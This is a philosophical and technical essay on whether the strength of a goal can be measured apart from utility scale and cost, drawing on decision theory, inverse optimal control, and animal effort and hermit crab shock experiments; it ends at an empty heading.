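# Whether the strength of a goal can be measured apart from utility scale and cost

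## What choices reveal about utility and what they leave open

Goal strength is how strongly a system, whether a person, an animal or an AI, wants an outcome. The outcome can be anything the system can pursue or pass up, such as food, money or a finished task. People usually talk about goal strength as a matter of degree. They say that one dog wants its dinner more than another does, or that a student wants to pass an exam more than she wants to go out tonight. It is much less clear whether these comparisons all refer to one quantity, and whether anyone could measure it apart from the costs the system faces and the scale an observer chooses. Psychologists have approached the problem through experiments on effort, while economists and philosophers have used decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices fit with its beliefs and desires.

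A common experiment is the progressive ratio schedule, in which an animal must do more work for each successive reward. Rivera, Guerrero Leon and colleagues (2025), in *A Progressive Ratio Task with Costly Resets Reveals Adaptive Effort-Delay Trade-Offs*, put hungry rats in a box with a lever for 45 minutes. The first sucrose pellet took one press, the second two, the third three, and so on. The rats worked fast at the start and tended to slow down as the required number of presses rose. Experimenters usually summarise a session by its breakpoint, the largest number of presses the animal completes for a single reward before it gives up. Hodos and Kalman (1963), in *Effects of increment size and reinforcer volume on progressive ratio performance*, counted an animal as having given up after 15 minutes without a response. They described that cut-off as arbitrary, but thought the breakpoint might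 be a useful index of how strong a reward is.

Suppose that one rat stops at 40 presses and another at 60. The second rat may have wanted the pellets more, but it may instead find each press less tiring, or press faster and so wait less for each pellet. Rivera and colleagues point out that a higher ratio takes more time as well as more work, so the breakpoint alone doesn't show which of the two made an animal stop. The available alternatives also affect how much a rat presses. When the experimenters activated a second lever, which reset the requirement to one press after a ten-second wait, the same rats made roughly 850 fewer presses per session on the food lever. The pellets were the same, and the drop doesn't imply that the rats had come to want sucrose less.

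Persistence is therefore ambiguous evidence. To find out how much of the ambiguity comes from too little data, it helps to start with an observer who knows how the system ranks every option, including gambles. No experimenter has that much data.

### Preference and utility

A system prefers A to B if it ranks A above B. Many economists equate the ranking with what the system would choose, while most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. A choice does not always reflect the ranking. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes, someone who is indifferent between two options may still pick one at random, and someone who prefers bananas may take an apple because they mistake a real banana for a wax one. Such cases do not mislead the ideal observer, who knows the ranking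 itself.

A bare ranking carries almost no information about strength. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" concluded that utility was nothing more than this order. That created a problem for any theory of risky choice, because averaging numbers that carry only an order makes no sense. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but lifts the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

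In 1926 Frank Ramsey worked out how to measure utility from preferences between gambles, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. For example, a system that prefers sucrose to chow and chow to nothing might be offered a choice between chow for certain and a gamble that yields sucrose with some probability and otherwise nothing. It will prefer the gamble when the probability of sucrose is close to one and the chow when it is close to zero. At some probability in between, the system finds the two equally good, and that probability is chow's utility on a scale where nothing is 0 and sucrose is 1. A value of 0.8 puts chow four fifths of the way from nothing to sucrose, while a value of 0.1 would make chow only a slight improvement on nothing compared with sucrose.

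This reading relies on expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of a gamble's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its chance. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that the system prefers options with higher expected utility. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, chow 8 and sucrose 10, then a gamble that gives sucrose with chance 0.8 and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, the same as chow.

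### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Some patterns of preference do not fit any such numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which ones do, and their theorem rests on four conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the system prefers one or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if it ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, it ranks C at least as high as A.
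- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so after the observer mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

The theorem also treats a gamble over gambles as equal to a single gamble with the same overall chances. Preferences have a utility function that represents them if and only if they meet these conditions.

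Real agents do not always meet the theorem's conditions. The economist Maurice Allais introduced a counterexample in the 1950s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells with 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The same people prefer a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, with the rest paying nothing in both. The two choices differ only in what the other 66 tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same on both sides, so this combination of preferences violates Independence. No utility function of this kind can represent such a person's preferences. Any help the theorem gives in measuring goal strength is therefore limited to systems whose preferences meet its conditions.

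For those systems the utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means an observer may only replace every utility u with au + b, where a is greater than zero. If a = 2 and b = 5, the utilities 0, 8 and 10 for nothing, chow and sucrose become 5, 21 and 25. The gap between nothing and chow grows from 8 to 16, and the ratio of sucrose's utility to chow's falls from 1.25 to about 1.19. But the gap between nothing and chow, divided by the gap between nothing and sucrose, is 0.8 both before (8/10) and after (16/20). This is the chance of sucrose at which the system finds the gamble and the chow equally good.

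It is easy to see why the change is harmless. If a gamble has expected utility E on the old numbers, it has aE + b on the new ones, and since a is positive the gambles stay in the same order. That no other change is harmless takes slightly more work, and Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, gives a short proof. Suppose that U and W both represent the same preferences. Take outcomes x and y, with x better than y, and any z between them. Let q be the chance of x, with y otherwise, that makes the gamble exactly as good as z. Since U represents the preferences,

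q = (U(z) − U(y)) / (U(x) − U(y)).

Since W represents the same preferences, q also equals (W(z) − W(y)) / (W(x) − W(y)). The system's preferences alone determine q, so the two fractions are equal. Solving for W(z) gives W(z) = aU(z) + b, where a = (W(x) − W(y)) / (U(x) − U(y)) and b = W(y) − aU(y). Both functions assign x a higher value than y, so a is positive. The same method works for outcomes better than x or worse than y.

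On the von Neumann–Morgenstern account, the observer picks the zero and unit of utility, much as we can choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit for temperature. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a rise from 50 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the number doubles on one scale but not on the other. For both temperature and utility, ratios between differences are the same whichever scale is used.

The free choice of zero is a common source of mistakes. Liron (2016), in *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, gives vanilla a utility of 3 and chocolate 8, so an even chance of chocolate or nothing is worth 4 and beats a certain vanilla. Adding 4 to only the two flavours' utilities makes them 7 and 12, and the preference appears to flip because half of 12 is 6. Readers soon pointed out that the utility of the gamble's losing outcome, getting neither flavour, must also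 rise from 0 to 4. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, which still beats 7. One reader added that a meaningful quantity needs three outcomes, because it takes three to form a ratio of differences. "It wants chocolate with strength 8" therefore has no content until someone specifies what the system gets otherwise and a second difference in utility to serve as the unit.

A complete record of one system's preferences gives the ratios between its utility differences, but not an absolute level of wanting. Theorists disagree about whether those differences measure how strongly the system wants things or only how it treats risk.

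### Five attempts

Most observers have much less than a complete record, often only the number of times the system tried. A small model shows how much they can infer from that number.

A system seeks a single success worth V to it. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the nth attempt costs nc, with V and c both in units of utility. The system keeps trying as long as the expected gain from the next attempt exceeds its cost, that is, while pV > nc. This policy is best for a maximiser of expected utility because an attempt is worth making if its expected gain exceeds its cost, and once an attempt fails that test, every later one would be worse.

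Let V = 110, p = 0.1 and c = 2. The expected gain from an attempt is 11. The fifth attempt costs 10 and the sixth would cost 12, so if every attempt fails, the system stops after the fifth. Two other systems behave the same way.

| | V | p | c | Expected gain, pV | Cost of 5th attempt | Cost of 6th attempt | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 110 | 0.1 | 2 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
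| V and c doubled | 220 | 0.1 | 4 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 5 |
| V halved, p doubled | 55 | 0.2 | 2 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 5 |

Five attempts imply that pV/c is above 5 and at most 6. The ratio is 5.5 in all three rows. An observer who knew that p was 0.1 and c was 2 could also infer that V is above 100 and at most 120. Without that knowledge, the count does not limit V.

A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if different values of it would always produce different data. V is not identifiable from the count, though the reason differs between the two alternative rows. More data would distinguish the system with half the V and twice the p from the original. It succeeds within five attempts about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the original. If it could buy certain success at a fixed price, it would pay at most 27.5 times c, while the original would pay up to 55 times c.

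No such test can distinguish the system with V and c doubled from the original. It would accept the same cost of 55 times c, take the same gambles and succeed equally often. Doubling every utility is a positive affine transformation with a = 2 and b = 0, so by the uniqueness result the two rows describe the same preferences. Either they are one system described with two sets of numbers, or they are two systems that differ in a way that no choice could reveal. The claim that the second system wants success twice as much, and minds the cost twice as much, needs evidence other than the system's choices.

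### Goal, cost and ability

The model separates three things that a count of attempts combines. The value of the goal, V, is what success is worth to the system compared with going without. The cost, c, is what the system gives up by trying. Ability is what the system can achieve if it tries, including how well it perceives, plans and acts, and it appears in the model mainly as p. The separation is imperfect, because a fitter animal may give up less with each attempt, so ability can also lower c. The system also acts on the chance of success it expects, which may differ from its real chance, so an overconfident system will keep trying for longer than an accurate one with the same V and c.

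The same problem arises in the laboratory. If a drug makes an animal work longer, it may have raised the value of the reward or reduced the perceived effort, and Bailey, Chun and colleagues (2020) argue in *Dissociating the Effects of Dopamine D2 Receptors* that ordinary tasks cannot distinguish the two. In their effort task, mice earned the same drop of milk either by pressing one lever a set number of times, from 1 to 160, or by holding another down for 5 or 10 seconds. Because the reward was the same, its value could not explain a preference for either lever. In their value task, mice pressed a lever for either a pellet or a sucrose solution, and the experimenters varied the strength of the solution and the number of presses required for a pellet. Haloperidol, which blocks the dopamine D2 receptor, altered choices in the effort task but not in the value task. This is good evidence that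 the drug acts on cost, but only on relative cost, because a drug that made pressing and holding harder in the same proportion would not change the choice between them.

A different method is to use the whole course of a session and not only the point where it ends. Olarte-Sánchez, Valencia-Torres and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative analysis of performance on a progressive-ratio schedule*, had rats press for sucrose solution or corn oil and fitted their rate of pressing, once they had started on a ratio, with the formula

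rate = 1 / (δ(1 + T/a)).

Here T is the time the previous reward took to earn, δ is the shortest time in which the animal can respond, and a is how long one reward keeps it active. When rewards come quickly, T is small and the response rate approaches 1/δ, the fastest the animal can physically respond. As rewards become rarer, the rate falls, but more slowly if a is large. The two parameters therefore affect different parts of the curve, and a single breakpoint could not have separated them. After a period at 80 per cent of their normal weight, the rats were allowed to eat freely at home, and a fell while δ did not change, as expected if a reflects how much the animal wants the food and δ what it is able to do. However, the formula has no separate term for how costly a press is to the animal, so a may still combine V and c.

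### Three questions about strength

Talk of how strongly a system wants something can be an answer to any of three questions, and the evidence for them differs.

Choices can show which of two goals one system wants more, because both goals belong to one set of preferences and so share a scale. If the system in the example had a second goal worth 150, with p and c as before, it would make seven attempts at that goal and five at the first, so the order of the counts would match the order of the values. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a man who gets out of bed because his sense of duty is stronger than his desire to stay there, and argues that claiming the reverse would be unintelligible without some further explanation. The comparison still depends on equal costs and equal chances, or on a correction for them.

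The amount of a given cost that a system will bear for a goal is measured in units of that cost, such as lever presses, minutes or money. In the example, the system will bear up to 55 times c for certain success and up to 5.5 times c for a single attempt. Rescaling its utilities doesn't change either figure, but choosing a different kind of cost does. An animal, for instance, that will press a lever many times for a pellet may not cross a cold room for it.

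Choices don't reveal whether one system wants something more than another does. If two systems both make five attempts, or one makes five and the other seven, their values of V could still be anything. Even knowing each system's complete preferences would not settle the question, because each system's utilities have their own zero and unit, and the theorem gives no way to match them.

There are four competing views of what goal strength is. On the first, it is an exchange rate, meaning how much of one thing, such as effort or money, the system will give up for another. On the second, it is the distance on a utility scale between getting the outcome and going without it. On the third, it is the size of a state inside the system, such as a state of a brain or a program, and that size governs how the system pursues the goal. On the fourth, it is persistence, the degree to which the system continues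 or returns toward the goal despite disturbance, failure or rising cost.

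## Strength as an exchange rate between goals and costs

Someone who would give up a week's pay for a concert ticket, but only an hour's pay for a cinema ticket, wants to go to the concert more. On the exchange-rate view, wanting it more just means being willing to give up more for it. The cost or good that an observer uses to measure this willingness is called the numeraire, which here is pay.

### The case from revealed preference

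Paul Samuelson laid the foundation for this view in 1938, when he rebuilt the theory of consumer demand on what people buy at given prices and incomes. His main assumption was that someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another will not buy the other when they can afford the first. Economists later showed that anyone whose choices meet consistency conditions of this kind behaves as if maximising a utility function. The approach became known as revealed preference.

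In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend revealed preference against colleagues who want economics to draw on psychology and neuroscience. They argue that "utility maximisation" and "choice" mean the same thing in standard economics, so utility is not a feeling that pushes people toward one option. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter that rejects revealed preference, agrees that utility is not something people seek or accumulate.

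Animals cannot report what they want, so biologists who study animal welfare have a practical reason to measure what animals will give up to get it. Marian Dawkins introduced the idea of consumer demand to the field in the 1980s, and argued that how much an animal will give up for something shows how much it matters to the animal. She wanted to find out whether animals suffer, so she did not need the stronger claim that wanting something is nothing more than being willing to give things up for it.

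The stronger claim needs its own argument, the core of which is already in the example of the system with V and c doubled. If two accounts of a system agree on every trade it would make, anyone who thinks they still describe different strengths has to explain what the difference is. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system toward a target, offers a richer example because engineers have worked out which differences between goals affect behaviour.

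### A system that corrects an error

A drone is x metres from the spot it should hold. Its motor pushes it with effort u, so that dx/dt = bu, where b measures how effective the motor is. The penalty at each moment is qx² + ru², where q is the weight on error and r is the weight on effort. The drone's controller sets u to minimise the total penalty over all future time.

Suppose that the drone pushes back in proportion to its error, so that u = −kx. The error then shrinks exponentially at rate bk, and if it starts at x₀ the total penalty comes to

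(q + rk²)x₀² / (2bk).

If k is too small the error lasts too long, and if k is too large the drone wastes effort. The total is lowest when k² = q/r, so the best correction is u = −√(q/r) x, and the error shrinks at rate b√(q/r). The general theory confirms that the best rule has this proportional form. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (Yu, Ni and Jiang, 2026) sets out that theory for tasks with a fixed end.

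The drone's k is 2 both when q = 4 and r = 1 and when q = 40 and r = 10, and it behaves identically in the two cases from every starting point. Its behaviour depends only on the ratio q/r, which is an exchange rate between error and pushing. At a ratio of 4, an error of one metre counts exactly as much as a push of two units.

Engineers treat the common size of the weights as arbitrary. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the controller unchanged, and that most studies remove the ambiguity by setting the effort weight to one. In the drone's case, this makes effort the numeraire. The problem of working backwards from behaviour to goals goes back to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 asked for all the performance measures under which a given control rule would be best, since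 there is never just one.

So far the example supports the exchange-rate view. It also shows how easily an observer can misread the rate.

| q | r | b | Push per metre of error | Rate at which the error shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Doubling b makes the error shrink twice as fast, although q, the weight on the error, stays the same. Quadrupling q instead would have the same effect on the drone's position, so an observer can tell the two changes apart only by also recording the effort. For the same error, the drone with the better motor pushes half as hard as the one with the higher q.

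Recording the effort may not be enough if wind also pushes the drone away from its spot, or if the drone tends to drift back by itself. The equation then becomes dx/dt = ax + bu. With a constant k, the observer sees only the combined effect, a − bk, which is the same for many pairs of a and b. Yu and colleagues show that a deadline can help, because the best k usually changes as the deadline approaches, and each new value of k adds an equation. If the error shrinks at rate 3 when k is 2 and at rate 1 when k is 1, then a − 2b = −3 and a − b = −1, which gives b = 2 and a = 1. An observer can therefore separate ability from the weights if the behaviour varies enough. The proof also assumes that the system acts optimally and that the observer knows how the penalty at the deadline relates to the penalty along the way.

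Even then, it may be unclear which cost the system is trading against its goal. Suppose a second drone is penalized for its own movement as well as its effort, with a total penalty of 4x² + 0.5u² + 0.5(bu)². When b is 1, this adds up to 4x² + u², so the second drone behaves exactly like the one in the table's first row. If both drones get a motor with b = 2, the first still has a k of 2, but the second's k falls to about 1.26, because each unit of effort now produces more of the movement it is penalized for. The two drones had different exchange rates all along, but the difference could not be seen in their behavior with the original motor.

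Such ties are common in problems with more variables. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) studies controllers that repeatedly plan a fixed number of steps ahead, and finds that a continuum of objectives can fit their actions equally well. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) argues that an observer who only wants to predict an agent's behaviour needs a good estimate of its control rule, even if the true cost function stays unknown. That is reasonable as long as nobody changes the motor. A defender of exchange rates therefore has to include the trades a system would make in conditions nobody has tried, as well as the trades it does make.

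### Pricing two goals in different costs

An observer who accepts this still has to choose a numeraire, the unit of cost used to measure strength, from many possible ones. It would be awkward if the choice changed the ranking of an animal's goals, so that it wanted food more than water when cost was counted in lever presses but less when cost was counted in minutes in the cold.

The ranking does not depend on the numeraire if the utility of getting a goal at a cost is the goal's value minus the cost, and the cost is the same whichever goal it is for. Suppose that food is worth 100 to an animal and water 25, compared with going without. Each lever press costs it 1, and m minutes in the cold cost it m². It will press up to 100 times for food and 25 for water, or sit in the cold for up to 10 minutes for food and 5 for water, so food ranks higher either way. This holds for any numeraire whose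 cost rises with its amount, because the most the animal will accept is the amount whose cost equals the goal's value, and that amount is larger for a more valuable goal. An advantage of the view is that an observer can rank the strengths of one system's goals from behaviour alone, without knowing any utilities.

This exchange rate does not give a single ratio of strength between two goals. The animal will make four times as many presses for food as for water, but will endure only twice as many minutes of cold. These ratios differ because each extra minute of cold is worse than the one before. The ratio would be the same for every kind of cost only if each cost grew in proportion to its amount, such as the number of presses or minutes.

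Rising marginal cost can also produce a wrong ranking if the observer ignores how long each animal has already been in the cold. An animal that has spent 20 minutes there has borne a cost of 400. For food it will accept a total cost of up to 500, which it reaches after about 2.4 more minutes. A fresh animal of the same kind would stay 5 minutes for water. An observer who compared only the 2.4 and 5 minutes would wrongly conclude that water mattered more.

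### Hermit crabs that leave their shells

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells, and Elwood (2012), in *Evidence for pain in decapod crustaceans*, notes that they strongly prefer some species of shell to others, both when they choose freely and when they fight over shells. In 2009, Elwood and Appel used electric shocks to test whether crabs' willingness to endure them to keep a shell gives the same ranking. Each crab occupied either a preferred flat periwinkle shell or a less preferred top shell, adapted to deliver shocks to the crab's abdomen. Some crabs received ten one-second shocks of 8 volts at 20-second intervals, and others received none.

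Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer of them left the preferred kind. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) describes a companion experiment from the same year as this one, in which the experimenters gave a shock every two seconds and raised the voltage each time. Crabs left the preferred shells at 17.7 volts on average and the less preferred ones at 14.99. The shocks therefore gave the same ranking of shells as free choice and fights, as they should if costs add up separately.

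One rival explanation is that the preferred shells insulated the crabs better. But Elwood (2025) reports in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* that the species of shell made no difference to the voltage at which crabs first flinched. The shocks thus seem to have reached them equally in both kinds of shell. This doesn't rule out a difference in the cost of leaving, however. Crabs would also stay longer in periwinkle shells if those were harder to climb out of.

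The voltages also don't show how much more the crabs wanted the better shell. The average voltage was 18 per cent higher for the preferred shells, but nobody knows how the unpleasantness of a shock grows with its voltage. Crabs that stayed longer had also received more shocks by the time they left.

In a later experiment, reported in *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*, Magee and Elwood (2016) shocked crabs in water that carried a predator's odour, the odour of a harmless animal or no added odour. They raised the voltage by one volt every ten seconds, up to 25. With the predator's odour, 41 per cent of the crabs left their shells, compared with 80 per cent for the harmless odour and 95 per cent for none. The voltage at which crabs left did not differ between the groups, but this measure omits the crabs that would have tolerated the most, because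 only crabs that left have a leaving voltage. The two measures largely agree once the crabs that stayed are counted. In the predator group, 59 per cent stayed to the end, so the median crab would have tolerated more than 25 volts, while in the other groups the median was below 25.

These results warrant caution. A highly concentrated odour from a harmless animal also kept crabs in their shells, so part of the effect may come from strong smells in general. Elwood took part in all of these hermit crab experiments and wrote the reviews that bring them together. Diggles (2018), in *Review of some scientific issues related to crustacean welfare*, considers the research on crustacean pain immature and says that it rests largely on a few disputed studies with poorly controlled variables. He is criticising the inference that crustaceans feel pain, and an exchange rate can be measured without that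 inference. But an uncontrolled variable that changed how readily crabs left their shells would also distort the measured exchange rate.

### Costs that change what they buy

The assumption that costs add up separately fails when incurring the cost changes how much the goal is worth. Suppose that food is worth 10 to an animal and water 8, and that a lever press costs 1. The animal will press up to 10 times for food and 8 times for water. Now suppose it must stand in the heat instead, where each minute also costs 1 but makes water worth an extra 0.5. It will stand there for up to 10 minutes for food. For water it will stay as long as 8 + 0.5m is at least m, which is up to 16 minutes. Water now ranks above food, and there is no more reason to use minutes as the numeraire than presses.

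Elwood and Appel's experiment provides a real example of this. Twenty seconds after the last shock, they offered a new shell of the same species to the crabs that had stayed in their shells. Shocked crabs approached it sooner than unshocked ones, probed it less before entering and were more likely to move in. Similar changes appeared in another experiment even after a day. Elwood takes this to mean that the shocks had made the crabs value their own shells less. If so, the shocks reduced the value of the very thing the crabs were enduring them to keep. This presumably affected both kinds of shell in much the same way, so the ranking between them is probably reliable. A comparison between a shell and food would not be, because shocks inside the shell would lower the shell's value in a way that, say, a long walk would not.

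Shocks lower the value of shelter when an animal receives them inside it, but they can also raise that value when the animal receives them outside. Crayfish that had received shocks in the open showed a stronger preference for the dark arms of a maze, which resemble burrows. The preference grew with the number of shocks and had almost disappeared after an hour.

A related problem is that an animal's exchange rates can change with hunger while an observer is measuring them. According to Elwood, food-deprived fish are less likely to give up feeding to avoid a shock, and *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* adds that fish also trade off shocks against staying near a companion. The exchange-rate view can accept that animals put up with more for food when hungry, since they do want it more then. But measuring an exchange rate takes time, and the animal gets hungrier while it works and less hungry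 when it eats. An observer who measures the rate for food before a meal and the rate for company after it therefore can't combine them into a single set of exchange rates.

Defenders can reply that the observer has described the goals too loosely. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* argues that someone may prefer coffee with cereal at seven in the morning and beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn, but that nobody simply prefers coffee to beer. Likewise, food for a hungry animal and food for a sated one could count as two goals, each with its own exchange rate.

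The reply works, but the chapter also shows that it relies on more than choices, which were supposed to be enough. Suppose that Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. No utility function fits these circular preferences. But if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different outcomes, the preferences are no longer circular. Any pattern of choice could be made consistent in this way, so the theory would no longer rule anything out. To prevent this, someone has to decide which differences between outcomes matter. The philosopher John Broome proposes to distinguish outcomes only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This rule is sensible, but it requires a judgement about what is rational, which nobody can infer from choices alone.

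### Wanting with nothing to trade

People want many things that they have no opportunity to make sacrifices for. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Marty, who may prefer that no hurricane strikes Puerto Rico or that Apple's share price doubles, though he can choose neither. If a goal's strength is how much a system sacrifices for it, Marty's wish about the hurricane seems to have no strength at all, which is absurd.

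The natural answer is to measure strength by what a system *would* give up to achieve the goal. Marty might give up a month's salary if that could turn the hurricane away, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The drone example already required this step, since the drones' exchange rates differed before anyone replaced a motor. This answer works well for most wants, but less well when the offer itself would spoil the goal. Someone who wants a friend to visit of her own accord cannot sensibly say what they would pay for it, because a paid visit would not be what they wanted. Here again the payment interacts with the goal, and this time there may be no other numeraire that avoids the problem.

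Strength is harder to define as an exchange rate for a system with only one goal and nothing to lose by pursuing it. As the drone's effort weight r falls toward zero, its push for a given error grows without limit. With r at zero, it would correct any error as fast as its motor allowed, whether q was 4 or 40. It would have no finite exchange rate, because there would be nothing to trade against correcting the error. A defender of the exchange-rate view can accept this and say that "strongly" and "weakly" have no meaning for such a system. This may be correct, though it sounds odd. Anyone who disagrees has to say how a drone that held this goal weakly would differ from one that held it strongly, even though the two would behave identically.

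### Whether a price is only evidence

Many people will feel that enduring a lot for something is a *sign* of wanting it strongly, much as a high thermometer reading is a sign of heat. They would say the crab holds on to its shell at 17 volts because it wants the shell so much. But if wanting the shell just means holding on to it, this explanation only repeats that the crab holds on. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* makes a similar complaint about economists who say nothing about where preferences come from. It argues that they could explain any choice only by repeating that the agent preferred what it chose.

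Defenders of the exchange-rate view reply that whatever explains an exchange rate need not be a truer measure of strength. A pound has a price in dollars, euros and bread, and we don't suppose that it also has a true strength apart from what it will buy. Interest rates and trade help to explain its price, but they are only causes of it. Similarly, something in the crab's nervous system explains why it holds on until 17 volts, but we need not call that thing the strength of its desire. Exchange rates are also not trivial as explanations, because they can support testable predictions. If costs add up separately, an animal that will press a lever more times for one goal than for another should also endure more minutes of cold for it, and that could turn out to be false.

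Mistaken beliefs cause the view more difficulty. Someone who mistakes a real banana for a wax one, as in the earlier example, will offer little for it however much they want a banana. A defender might define strength as the most a system would give up if it were fully informed, but choices alone often can't show whether a system is misinformed. A crab that stays in its shell may value the shell highly, or it may overestimate the danger outside. To tell which, an observer has to find out what the crab expects as well as what it does. Otherwise, what the crab gives up to keep its shell reflects both how much it wants the shell and how dangerous it thinks the outside is, so it can't measure wanting alone.

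The exchange-rate view works best when a system's goals keep the same order whichever cost serves as the numeraire, but this agreement also gives the view's opponents some support. In the examples above, the orders agreed because each goal had a single value that all the costs were set against. If an animal's goals kept the same order in presses, cold and shocks, the simplest explanation might well be that each goal has a single quantity that governs all three exchange rates. The defender can call that quantity merely a cause of the rates, but it would then be hard to maintain that there is nothing further to measure.

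## Strength as a distance on a utility scale

The animal that worked for food and water wanted food more by either measure, but it accepted four times as many lever presses for food as for water and only twice as many minutes of cold. On the distance view, there is a definite answer to how much more it wanted food, because having each thing lies a certain distance above going without it on a utility scale.

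A ranking of options does not determine the distances between them on a utility scale, so measuring a goal's strength as such a distance requires richer data. Researchers have used comparisons between improvements, how often a system chooses each of two options, and how long it takes to choose.

### Comparing improvements

Economists were already discussing such comparisons when ordinalism was new. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) cites a 1909 passage in which Pareto claimed that a consumer can know which of two changes in what he has would satisfy him more. Pareto thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange revived them in 1934. The mathematician Franz Alt soon showed that Lange's proof was unsound and found axioms that do yield a scale.

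Suppose that someone can compare the step from x up to w with the step from z up to y. A utility function u represents these comparisons if the step from x to w is at least as large exactly when

u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z).

Such a function exists only if the comparisons are consistent. For example, if going from x to w is the bigger of two gains, then going back from w to x must be the bigger of the two corresponding losses.

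An observer who knows only which gaps in utility are larger can work out their ratios by finding steps of equal size. Suppose the animal ranks sugar water and milk between plain water and food, and these four steps are equal for it: from getting nothing to water, from water to sugar water, from sugar water to milk, and from milk to food. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and water has 25, then food has 100. The gap between water and food is three times the gap between getting nothing and water.

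This method also removes the disagreement between presses and cold. The animal would press 25 times or sit in the cold for 5 minutes to exchange water for sugar water, and would do the same for each of the other three steps. The four steps are equal by either cost, so both costs give a ratio of four between food and water. The observer uses the cost only to match steps and doesn't need to know how quickly the cold becomes unpleasant.

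Many economists doubted that comparisons of improvements had anything to do with choice. R. G. D. Allen objected in 1935 that acts of choice cannot express such comparisons, so an observer would have to rely on introspection. Introspection may not help much either. Allais once asked people whether their preference for inheriting 400 million over 200 million would be stronger than their preference for inheriting 300 million over 100 million. Bouyssou and Vansnick report in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque* that the economist Mark Machina said he would answer by asking what the question meant.

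In 1955 the philosopher Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed interpreting the question in terms of choice. An observer could find out how much people will pay, or how hard they will work, to replace one thing with another, as with the presses and minutes above. The observer could also offer a choice between two exchanges. Suppes and Winet imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer, and who may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, the step from toaster to waffle iron is larger for her than the step from waxer to blender.

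Measuring strength by payment or work assumes that costs add up separately, which the hermit crabs' shocks seem to have violated. Direct exchanges don't need a separate cost, but if both exchanges are for the worse, the housewife would refuse both, and an experimenter would have to force her to pick one. Baccelli and Mongin reply that the instructions in most choice experiments are just as artificial. An observer can also offer the reverse exchanges, which are both for the better, and rely on the rule that the bigger gain is also the bigger loss when reversed.

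Allen could have pressed his objection further. The housewife ends up with either a waffle iron and a waxer or a toaster and a blender, so her choice reveals an ordinary ranking of two pairs. That ranking compares steps only if the value of each appliance does not depend on what else she owns. Someone with a small kitchen might reject the blender because it won't fit next to the toaster. Baccelli and Mongin nevertheless conclude that exchanges without risk are the best of Suppes's proposals, because they involve real choices and their axioms are about differences in preference. But the evidence is thin. Suppes and Duncan Luce wrote in 1965 that they knew of no experiment that had measured utility differences by payment or work.

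Finding equal steps also requires enough different outcomes. Suppose the only outcomes are nothing, water and food, and the animal finds the step from water to food larger than the step from nothing to water. Bouyssou and Vansnick point out that utilities of 0, 1 and 3 fit these comparisons, and so do 0, 1 and 4. The step from water to food is twice as large as the other step with the first set of numbers and three times as large with the second.

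Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, considers it a serious limitation that the standard theorems fix the ratios between utility differences only if there are infinitely many options or the options are equally spaced. He also doubts that people perceive their own preferences as precisely as a thermometer measures heat. In his alternative, the step from nothing to food must be at least as large as either the step from nothing to water or the step from water to food, but it need not equal their sum. We could then say that one step is larger than another, but not that it is three times as large.

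Even with endlessly many options, the ratios depend on a convention. Baccelli and Mongin note that an observer could represent the size of a step by dividing utilities instead of subtracting them. Nothing, water, sugar water, milk and food would then have the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the four steps would still be equal, because each doubles the value. The comparisons are unchanged, but food's value is now eight times water's. An observer who decides to subtract can compare improvements with a unit, such as the step from nothing to water, but still chooses which step to use and where to put the zero.

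### Gambles and strength

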